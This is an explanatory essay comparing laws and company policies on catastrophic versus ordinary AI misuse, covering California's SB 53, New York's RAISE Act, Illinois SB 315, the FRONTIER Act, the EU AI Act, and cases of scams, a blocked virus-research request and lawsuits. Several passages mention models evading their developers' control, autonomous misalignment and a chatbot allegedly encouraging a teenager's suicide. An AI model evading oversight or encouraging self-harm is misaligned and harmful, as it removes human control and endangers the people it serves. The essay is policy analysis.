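# Regulating Catastrophic Misuse of Advanced AI Models Versus Ordinary Misuse

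## How an AI model comes to be misused, and who could stop it

AI misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm. Most of it resembles older wrongdoing, such as fraud, harassment, and small-scale hacking. Governments and AI companies also worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Misuse that could cause mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage is called catastrophic misuse, though exact definitions differ. Harmful use below that scale is ordinary misuse. General criminal and civil law covers most ordinary misuse, mainly by holding the person who did the harm responsible. Some recent laws specifically address catastrophic misuse and put duties on the companies that build the models.

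In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned the accounts of a scam network that was very likely working from Cambodia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, write and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. Some of the scammers posed as police and demanded fines for made-up offences. Their own conversations suggest that they may have reached hundreds of people and that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the sums. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

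The other case began in May, when an automated filter at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, a mosquito-borne virus that causes weeks or months of fever and severe pain, in ways related to how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous, and according to the application it would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies, but it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," the company's head of threat intelligence told Volz of the New York Times in *Anthropic says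 it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

The scam had victims, an obvious motive and plenty of existing crimes to charge, while the grant application had no victim and perhaps no wrongdoer. A legislator who considered possible future harm, not just past harm, could worry more about the virus than the scam, and could want somebody to act before anyone knew whether the applicants were after a weapon or a vaccine. People disagree about whether that is a good reason for different law, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how people get access to a model and who could prevent the harm.

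### Models, weights and the people around them

ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose AI models, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model consists of layers of simple, connected processing units, and that training adjusts the strength of each connection until the model's output improves. These strengths are numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

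A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because computing power is easier to measure than capability, several lawmakers define frontier models by the amount used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

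Usually a model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can then filter requests and answers, keep records and close accounts, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic were able to act. But developers don't always have complete information. The chikungunya request came from a platform that hid its customers' location and used a service under which Anthropic retained no content.

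Alternatively, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such an open-weight model, that its safeguards against misuse are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives an early example, in which users of the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Another of Anthropic's cases also shows the difference in control. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on models installed on the premises, so when Anthropic banned the account, the design work with Claude stopped but the platform stayed in operation.

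Three roles recur in the laws. The developer trains a model and decides how to release it. The deployer builds the model into a product or service. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows American state legislatures, gives the example of businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers, and notes that SB 53 is unusual in regulating developers rather than deployers. The user uses the model for some purpose. In practice, these roles can blur. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and was using Claude to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio was both the deployer and the wrongdoer, and the people typing into the apps, who would ordinarily be called the users, were the victims.

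### From intention to harm

Researchers have described how misuse of a model leads to harm in several ways. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts with the development of a capability and follows it through diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Another description follows a person who intends harm, gets access to a model, obtains output from it, and acts on that output in the physical or digital world, causing damage. Different people can interrupt each step.

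**Intention.** Police and courts are the main actors here. The prospect of punishment may deter a person, and police can step in once they learn of a plan. In late August 2026 they arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that he used AI to plan it, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026). But the developer may be the only one who has seen the plan and can report it. After some users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, OpenAI closed their accounts but did not report them to the police, and no American law required it to, according to Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT* (2026), a Romanian broadcaster's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

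**Access.** A developer that offers its model as a service can check who its customers are, refuse those in certain countries and cut off abusers. An app maker or reseller that sits between the developer and the user can do the same. Cloud companies rent out the hardware that large models need, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that many of them probably already screen customers against American sanctions lists and could extend that screening to likely misusers of AI. None of these controls is very reliable. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request was back on Anthropic's service within days of the ban. When a model's weights are open, there is no account to close, and the hardware provider may be the only company that can still refuse access, if the user needs to rent hardware at all.

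At the output stage, the developer can train the model to refuse, and the developer or deployer can add filters and watch for patterns across many requests. Blocking misuse at this stage tends to block some legitimate use too, because a single request or output often lacks the context needed to tell them apart. A question about the best ways to hack a particular network might come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and a romance scammer's message, read alone, looks like an ordinary love letter.

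An AI model's output often harms nobody until someone acts on it. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 on an ordinary laptop. To make any of them, someone would still need ingredients, equipment and skill. Companies that synthesise chemicals to order can screen orders and alert the police, and Anderljung and Hazell think such controls probably matter more in this case than anything done to the software.

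Online crime relies on supplies such as web domains, phone numbers and bank accounts. HotHardware's *FBI And Google Crush AI Scam Ring Behind 1.59 Million Phishing URLs* (2026) describes an operation against a phishing ring that used generative AI to write text messages and clone well-known companies' websites. Google filed a civil suit to seize the ring's domains, the big American phone carriers worked with Google on filtering the texts, and the FBI pursued the people behind the ring. The article does not describe any role for the company that trained the model as its developer.

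**Harm.** Once an attack is under way, its targets can still defend themselves and then limit or repair the damage. Bernardi and colleagues describe a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to one recipient, to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The firm can train its employees to spot them and restrict who may open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the theft is the initial harm, and the larger harm comes when a foreign state buys the documents and builds the weapon. The firm can reduce that larger harm by, for instance, placing misleading documents on its servers beforehand. An outbreak has comparable stages, with public-health services as the defenders, although the time available and the chance of undoing the damage may be very different.

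### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The chain above begins with someone who intends harm. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse by that intent, which excludes accidents and incompetence. If a patient dies because a clinic relied on a model's mistaken advice about a dose, nobody has misused the model. Loss of control is also distinct from misuse, and refers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.

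Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish misuse from what they call autonomous misalignment and from organisational failure. In misuse, the system may do exactly what the user asks, and the danger comes from the request. In autonomous misalignment, the system's behaviour departs from the objectives or limits people intended. In organisational failure, divided responsibility and bad incentives lead a company or agency to produce a dangerous result without any malicious person or misaligned system. Making a model follow instructions more faithfully reduces the danger of misalignment, but it does nothing to stop a user with harmful instructions and may even give that user a better tool.

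Laws do not always separate misuse from malfunction. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" for three things a frontier model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. Helping with a weapon is misuse in the ordinary sense of the word, but evading control is not. The clause on unsupervised conduct could cover a criminal who starts a model and leaves it to run, or a model that nobody told to attack anything. California's legislators also mention malicious uses and malfunctions together in the law's opening findings. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that phrase for the effects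 of widespread adoption, such as lost jobs, and treats malicious use and malfunctions separately. So a duty that a legislature adopts with bioterrorists in mind may also govern how a company guards against its own model, and evidence about one danger can be used to support rules about another.

### Law before the harm and law after it

Preventive regulation applies before any harm occurs. Under SB 53, large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release summaries of their assessments by the time they release the model. A developer that skips these steps breaks the law even if its model never hurts anyone.

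Criminal and civil law mostly apply after harm has occurred. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have charged three people who allegedly used AI to imitate the voices of executives and lawyers and trick companies into wiring more than $129 million. According to Katersky, in *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies of $129M* (2026), the alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, and the first arrest came months later, in June 2026. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison.

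The boundary between preventing misuse and responding to it afterwards is blurred. Criminal law also punishes attempts, so someone who tries to kill and fails can be charged with attempted murder. Much of the effect of penalties comes from deterrence, which is why Bernardi and colleagues class a credible threat of punishment among the measures that stop people from trying. Rules about who pays afterwards can also give someone other than the wrongdoer a reason to prevent harm. American cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, so financial institutions have a reason to invest in security.

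Lawmakers have to decide which kinds of misuse general law can handle and which need their own preventive rules. They also have to decide who should have the duty to prevent misuse. It could fall on the developer, through how it builds, tests, secures and releases a model, or on the users, suppliers, police and defenders further along the chain. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone could accept that biological weapons need special rules but want those rules to bind the firms that sell the materials. Another person might see no need for a separate category and want developers to stop romance scams as well as biological attacks.

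## What laws and company policies define as catastrophic misuse

Most American lawmakers who want rules for catastrophic misuse now work from the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's Senate Bill 53. New York and Illinois adopted it almost word for word, and the main bill in Congress starts from the same text. The definition covers some misuse and some malfunction, but small details of its wording exclude some misuse that most people would call catastrophic.

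In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to meet three conditions together:

- By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, its developer creates a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing materially to a serious harm.
- The harm is large enough: more than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage would exceed $1 billion.
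- The harm arises from a single incident involving one of the three kinds of conduct already mentioned: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evasion of control.

Summaries of SB 53 often describe its definition of catastrophic risk imprecisely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* presents the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make any expert help with a weapon a catastrophic risk, however few people it endangered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, mentions "more than 50 deaths" in its synopsis, although 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. The committee had the final wording by then, since LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the last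 amendment to 5 September and the governor's signature to 29 September.

### The conditions one at a time

SB 53's definition covers risks, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the law doesn't define either word or set a minimum probability. In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable danger is one that a reasonable person could anticipate, and a material one is serious enough to affect a decision. Two developers could still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mass poisoning is material. In practice, each large developer makes the first judgement, because it sets its own risk thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to providing a test. It would treat a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected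 benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

The four developer activities cover more than selling access to a model. "Storage" includes keeping weights that thieves could copy if they are badly guarded, and "use" includes running a model internally, which a developer may do before selling access. The developer's contribution has to be material, which seems to be a looser test than making the harm possible. If a model helps a group make a nerve agent six months sooner than it would have alone, it is natural to say that the model contributed materially, even though it was not necessary.

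Property includes intangible property, so stolen data or money can count towards the billion-dollar threshold. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A long blackout might damage little equipment but still cost a region several billion dollars by closing factories and disrupting plans. Whether it met the threshold would depend on how broadly a court interpreted "loss of property".

SB 53 also does not define "single incident". Releasing a pathogen that infects people for a year looks like one incident, because all the infections follow from one release. A criminal who breaks into a hundred companies one after another, costing each $20 million, does $2 billion in damage, but probably through a hundred incidents. The phrase matters most for fraud, where large total losses usually come from many victims who each lose a modest amount.

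The word "frontier" also limits the definition, since it excludes a smaller model that helped with the same weapon. In California's SB 53, the protections for employees who report dangers use a parallel definition that covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, regardless of the computing power used to train it. Both definitions cover the same kind of harm, so the frontier limit reflects the legislators' choice about which developers to burden.

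### A person with a weapon, a model on its own

The weapons clause covers a model that assists a person, even if the person does everything else. It clearly covers helping a terrorist with each stage of culturing a pathogen. The cyberattack clause, however, applies only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore appears to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a person directs the model, choosing the targets and approving each step.

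On the plain wording, such an attack falls outside the definition even if it kills thousands of people. The weapons clause covers only CBRN weapons, and the clause on evading control does not apply because the model is doing what its user wants. The attacker would still be a criminal under ordinary law, but the developer's duty to assess and manage catastrophic risk would not clearly cover the risk of this kind of use.

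The sentence's structure applies "no meaningful human oversight" to cyberattacks, and a court would have to disregard that to read the clause more broadly. Two other parts of SB 53 support a broader reading. The legislature's findings at the start list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that prompted the law, a phrase that easily covers hacking by people, and under a later section, courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The word "meaningful" is more plausibly open to interpretation. Someone who types one instruction and leaves the model running overnight has arguably left it unsupervised, while someone who checks in every few hours falls somewhere between supervising it and not.

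The clause on unsupervised attacks and the clause on help with pathogens rest on different views of whether punishing the human is enough. The first can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a directed attack has an obvious culprit whom the police can pursue, while an unsupervised one may not. But that reasoning applies equally to a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen, and the legislature did not rely on it there.

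The FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause, so that helping a person develop or release one would count. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so the term could be read as narrowly as tools for wrecking power stations or as broadly as any working malicious code. The bill also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available", which changes the test from how skilled the help is to how hard it is to get elsewhere.

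### What does not count

SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a version of marginal risk, the idea that a developer should be responsible only for what its model adds to what people could already do. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's model that gives the same answer, because then each careless release would lower the standard for the next one.

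It is less clear how the exclusion applies to advice. The facts in a protocol may all be published, but a model's diagnosis of why a particular culture keeps dying is not. Since the exclusion covers "information", a developer could argue that the diagnosis only rearranges public facts. The better reading is probably that tailored troubleshooting is not available "in a substantially similar form", and it would be odd for the law to ignore help that an expert can give and a library cannot. The FRONTIER Act keeps the same exclusion but is even less clear, because its weapons clause does not require the public source to be something other than a model. Help from a freely downloadable model might count as publicly available under that clause but not under the other.

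The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so developers do not have to treat the lawful work of an American weapons laboratory as a catastrophic risk. This exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. A third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

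Under the enacted law, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. The committee analysis lists this rule with the exclusions, but the law states it separately, as a rule for counting damage. An attack that destroys $200 million of a company's data therefore stays below the damage threshold, even if it also wipes $10 billion off the company's market value. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the FRONTIER Act have the same rule.

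### How the figures changed

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 set the threshold for "critical harm" at mass casualties, which it did not quantify, or $500 million in damage. Several of its clauses were broader than those in SB 53. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions, even if a person directed the attack, and it included a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity.

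An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final text lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the dollar figure. The bill's published findings include no reason for choosing 50 over 100. According to the committee analysis, most of the other late changes narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. Legislators added the exclusions for public information, share value and federal activity, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

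New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a version of the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares this with California's threshold of 50 people. New York's version also had a stricter causal test. When a person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced. This test suits a lawsuit after an attack better than an assessment before one, because rare disasters are not probable consequences. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, brought key definitions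 into line with California's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's threshold of 50 people and its looser causal test.

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to the other two. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms this, including the requirement that a cyberattack be unsupervised. The definitions in all three states therefore have the same gap for cyberattacks directed by a person.

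Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which kept the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft had dropped the words "single incident", which would have let harms accumulate across incidents. Obernolte and Trahan restored the words seven weeks later in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since been reworking that bill, perhaps without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though the changes described there concern state law, incident reports and audits.

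Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the draft uses the familiar figures but a shorter list of causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The danger would also have to be imminent, because the definition determines when the government may block a model.

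### Definitions without numbers, and much larger numbers

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty threshold. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, names four such risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the damage they can do, which includes attacks that a person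 directs. The American definitions have no equivalent to the manipulation category, and its harm would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

OpenAI sets a far higher threshold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and guarding against dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it also meets other criteria, including that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023.

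*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) gives no figure for how large a harm must be to count as severe. It is concerned with harms large enough to significantly harm humanity, and says that harm which happens regularly is not severe. This is a useful rule of thumb, because societies tend to have police, insurers and hospitals in place for regular harms. Taken literally, it is strange, because mass-casualty attacks would stop being severe once they happened every year.

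| Text | Scale of harm | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million | CBRN | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | CBRN | Only as a crime the model commits without meaningful human intervention | No |
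| SB 53 (2025), amended RAISE Act (2026), Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | CBRN, with expert-level help | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | Same figures | Weapons of mass destruction | Included | No |
| FRONTIER Act, bill (July 2026) | Same figures | CBRN and cyber, with help not publicly available | Unsupervised attacks, and help with cyber weapons | Yes |
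| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Same figures, if imminent | Biological only | Included | Not reported |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No figure | CBRN | Large-scale attacks, including those people direct | No |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical | Included | No |

### Why the figures are so far apart

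The dollar thresholds differ partly because they measure different things. California's $1 billion threshold counts damaged or lost property, while OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions counts economic damage, which would include losses from factories closed by a blackout. The same attack could cause $2 billion in damage by California's measure and $50 billion by OpenAI's. This difference doesn't explain the whole gap between the dollar thresholds, or any of the gap between 50 people and thousands.

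Differences in purpose seem to only partly explain why the figures vary. A legislature that only wants companies to publish their assessments can set a low threshold, while a company deciding when to hold back a product will prefer a high one. SB 53 does use lower thresholds for other purposes, such as requiring a developer to report a loss of control that injures one person. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the FRONTIER Act require no harm. But SB 1047 had heavier duties than SB 53 and a lower dollar figure. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development of AI in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk. This drastic power uses the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion,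 as California's disclosure requirements.

The figures don't appear to have been calculated. Dividing California's property-loss threshold by its casualty threshold gives about $20 million per death or serious injury. The same division gives $10 million for the first RAISE Act and something like $100 million for OpenAI's definition, if one takes that definition to mean 2,000 people and $200 billion. Nobody seems to have argued for any of these rates. Bargaining and copying explain the American numbers better. Once three states had the same text, they had a practical reason to keep it, because developers could work to one definition.

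The exact threshold may hardly matter for biological weapons. A developer testing whether its model could help someone spread a contagious disease cannot tell in advance whether 60 or 60,000 people would die, and would presumably take the same precautions either way. The threshold matters more for cyberattacks and theft, where losses vary widely and a company could honestly conclude that the likely damage is $300 million.

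### Which ingredients are essential

Every definition includes scale, though the European one doesn't quantify it. A definition also needs to require some causal contribution from the model, because without that link there is no ground for putting a duty on its developer. "Materially contribute" seems about right for rules that apply before any harm occurs. A stricter test, like the one New York abandoned, would excuse developers from preparing for attacks that are possible but unlikely, which are most of the attacks that worry people.

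The list of weapons and conduct is mainly a practical aid. Developers can use it to decide what to test for, which they can't do with "grave harm" alone. But the list has no moral significance of its own, and when it excludes a human-directed attack on a water system but includes an unsupervised theft of the same value, it no longer serves the category's purpose. The FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons is an improvement for that reason, although the term is vague.

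Without the single-incident rule, small unsupervised frauds that added up to a billion dollars over several years could become a catastrophic risk, and the line between catastrophic and ordinary misuse would depend mostly on the period over which losses were counted. Some people would welcome that, since the victims of many small frauds lose as much in total as the victims of one large one. But the rule belongs in the definition if the separate category is meant for events that overwhelm courts, hospitals and insurers all at once.

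OpenAI's criteria include irreversibility, and the EU Code lists it among the features that can make a risk systemic, but none of the three state definitions mentions it. Under those state definitions, 51 deaths and a billion dollars of property damage are equally catastrophic, even though a solvent company or its insurer can pay for the property damage.

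## Ordinary misuse under general law, and cases near the line

Harm that falls outside the catastrophic definitions is usually still illegal. Most criminal offences depend on what a person does and intends, whatever the tool. Wire fraud, a federal crime in the United States, is a scheme to get money or property by deception over electronic communications. A scammer who gets his lies from ChatGPT commits the same offence as one who writes them himself, and faces the same maximum penalty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies equally to intruders who write their own code and those who get it from a model. Laws against stalking, harassment and blackmail work in much the same way.

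In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues for relying mainly on general law because "fraud is fraud" regardless of the technology. He contrasts this approach with rules for particular uses of AI, such as the EU AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions in schools and workplaces, which has medical and safety exceptions. A teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood from her face, so Ball sees no obvious reason to forbid software from doing the same. He would still update general law where AI makes new crimes possible. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take a similar view of identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, which are already crimes, but accept that some harmful uses of AI may need new laws.

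A few offences depend on how the offender made something. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that was neither obscene nor made with real children, so American prosecutors tend to rely on obscenity law when images are wholly synthetic. Many laws against sharing intimate pictures without consent had a different gap, because legislators wrote them with real photographs in mind. Congress addressed this with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

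### A preventive rule for an ordinary harm

The European Union went further and regulated the tools. EU lawmakers acted after global outrage over non-consensual nude images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January 2026 to demand stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

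The EU ban on "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026 and is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. It covers child sexual abuse material as well as non-consensual intimate images. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), companies may not market a system for the purpose of making such content, or any system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Deployers also may not use a system to make it.

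The requirement for reasonable safety measures is a preventive duty that applies to a harm far below catastrophic scale. One fake nude may devastate the person it depicts, but it doesn't kill 50 people. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the law through, defended the ban in the European Parliament's *AI Act* on the grounds that the apps' victims are "overwhelmingly women" and that the apps are meant to humiliate them. A legislature can evidently put duties on developers for ordinary misuse when the harm to each victim is serious and the tool has little other use.

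This misuse is also easier to recognise than most, which probably helps. A system can often detect that a user has uploaded a photograph of a clothed person and asked for a nude version. It can't determine whether that person consented, so a cautious developer will presumably block some lawful images too. A romance scammer's message has no comparable sign of misuse, and a duty to take reasonable measures against romance scams would be much harder to define.

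### How negligence and consumer law reach the developer

Negligence law can make a company pay for harm it did not intend. The injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. Causation is harder to prove when the company's failure led to harm only through someone else's crime, because courts often hold the criminal alone responsible unless the company could have foreseen the crime.

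Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several suits that raise this problem. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, claims that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs in the suspect's messages or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. In product law, misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend, so the term does not imply that Raine wanted to hurt anyone else, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about a user who did want to hurt others.

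Consumer-protection law avoids some of this difficulty because a state can sue a company for deceiving its customers without tracing a particular injury to a particular answer. Eight states sued OpenAI on this basis on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their central allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states filed separately but have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints.

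The eight states' allegations mix misuse with other harms. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) mentions help with planning mass shootings, which is misuse, alongside harmful medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, which generally are not. The states still have to prove these allegations. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT deals with young users. They also want OpenAI to stop developing models capable of improving themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed to that demand, a consumer deception case would restrict frontier research in a way that no American legislature has enacted.

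Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several OpenAI companies as defendants. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the American privacy group EPIC, lists claims under the state's deceptive practices law, for public nuisance and for breach of the duty of care, and uses the suit to argue that "No law has an AI exemption." Florida later asked for a temporary injunction against developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. General law therefore has some preventive power, because a court can order a company to change its conduct before the next injury, though usually only after somebody has sued over an earlier one.

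### Five cases against California's definition

The table below compares five cases, two of them hypothetical, with the definition in California's SB 53. Because SB 53 is about risks, a developer might have to plan for a danger even if the harm that occurred was small. The table shows only whether the events themselves have the features that the definition requires.

| Case | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in property? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Main general law |
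|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of small frauds | Yes, in total | Probably not | Only if the model acts unsupervised | Fraud |
| Ransomware in hospitals | Probably not | Yes | Only if the model acts unsupervised | Hacking, extortion, homicide |
| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Not on the known facts | Arguable | Probably not | Hacking, economic espionage |
| Shooting planned with a chatbot | No | Yes | No | Murder, negligence |
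| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Unfair competition, nuisance |

Suppose criminals use AI to cheat five million people out of $250 each. The total loss of $1.25 billion is above SB 53's property threshold. The law's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences (getting property by lying), but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The losses must also come from a single incident. A court might accept that they did if one gang launched one unsupervised system that cheated everybody, but this would be very hard to argue if ten thousand unrelated gangs each cheated 500 people.

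Each of these frauds is a crime, but police rarely have time to investigate a $250 loss, especially if the suspect is abroad. No single gang would be responsible for the full $1.25 billion, either. If all the gangs used the same model, its developer would have some connection to every loss, but so would many of the banks and phone companies that carried the payments and messages. This is a reason to ask one of those companies to do more, but legislators would still have to decide which one.

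**Hospital ransomware.** A gang uses a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attack shuts down several hospitals, and three patients die. The federal hacking law allows a life sentence for intentionally damaging a computer and knowingly or recklessly causing a death. The gang has also committed extortion.

Proving that the attack caused the deaths may be difficult. In September 2020, ransomware forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away an ambulance, and the patient died after a longer journey to another city. Prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but dropped it because they couldn't show that the delay had killed her. The same uncertainty affects the casualty threshold. Cancelled operations and late test results might seriously injure more than 50 people, but some of those injuries would appear months later, and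 doctors could disagree about their cause.

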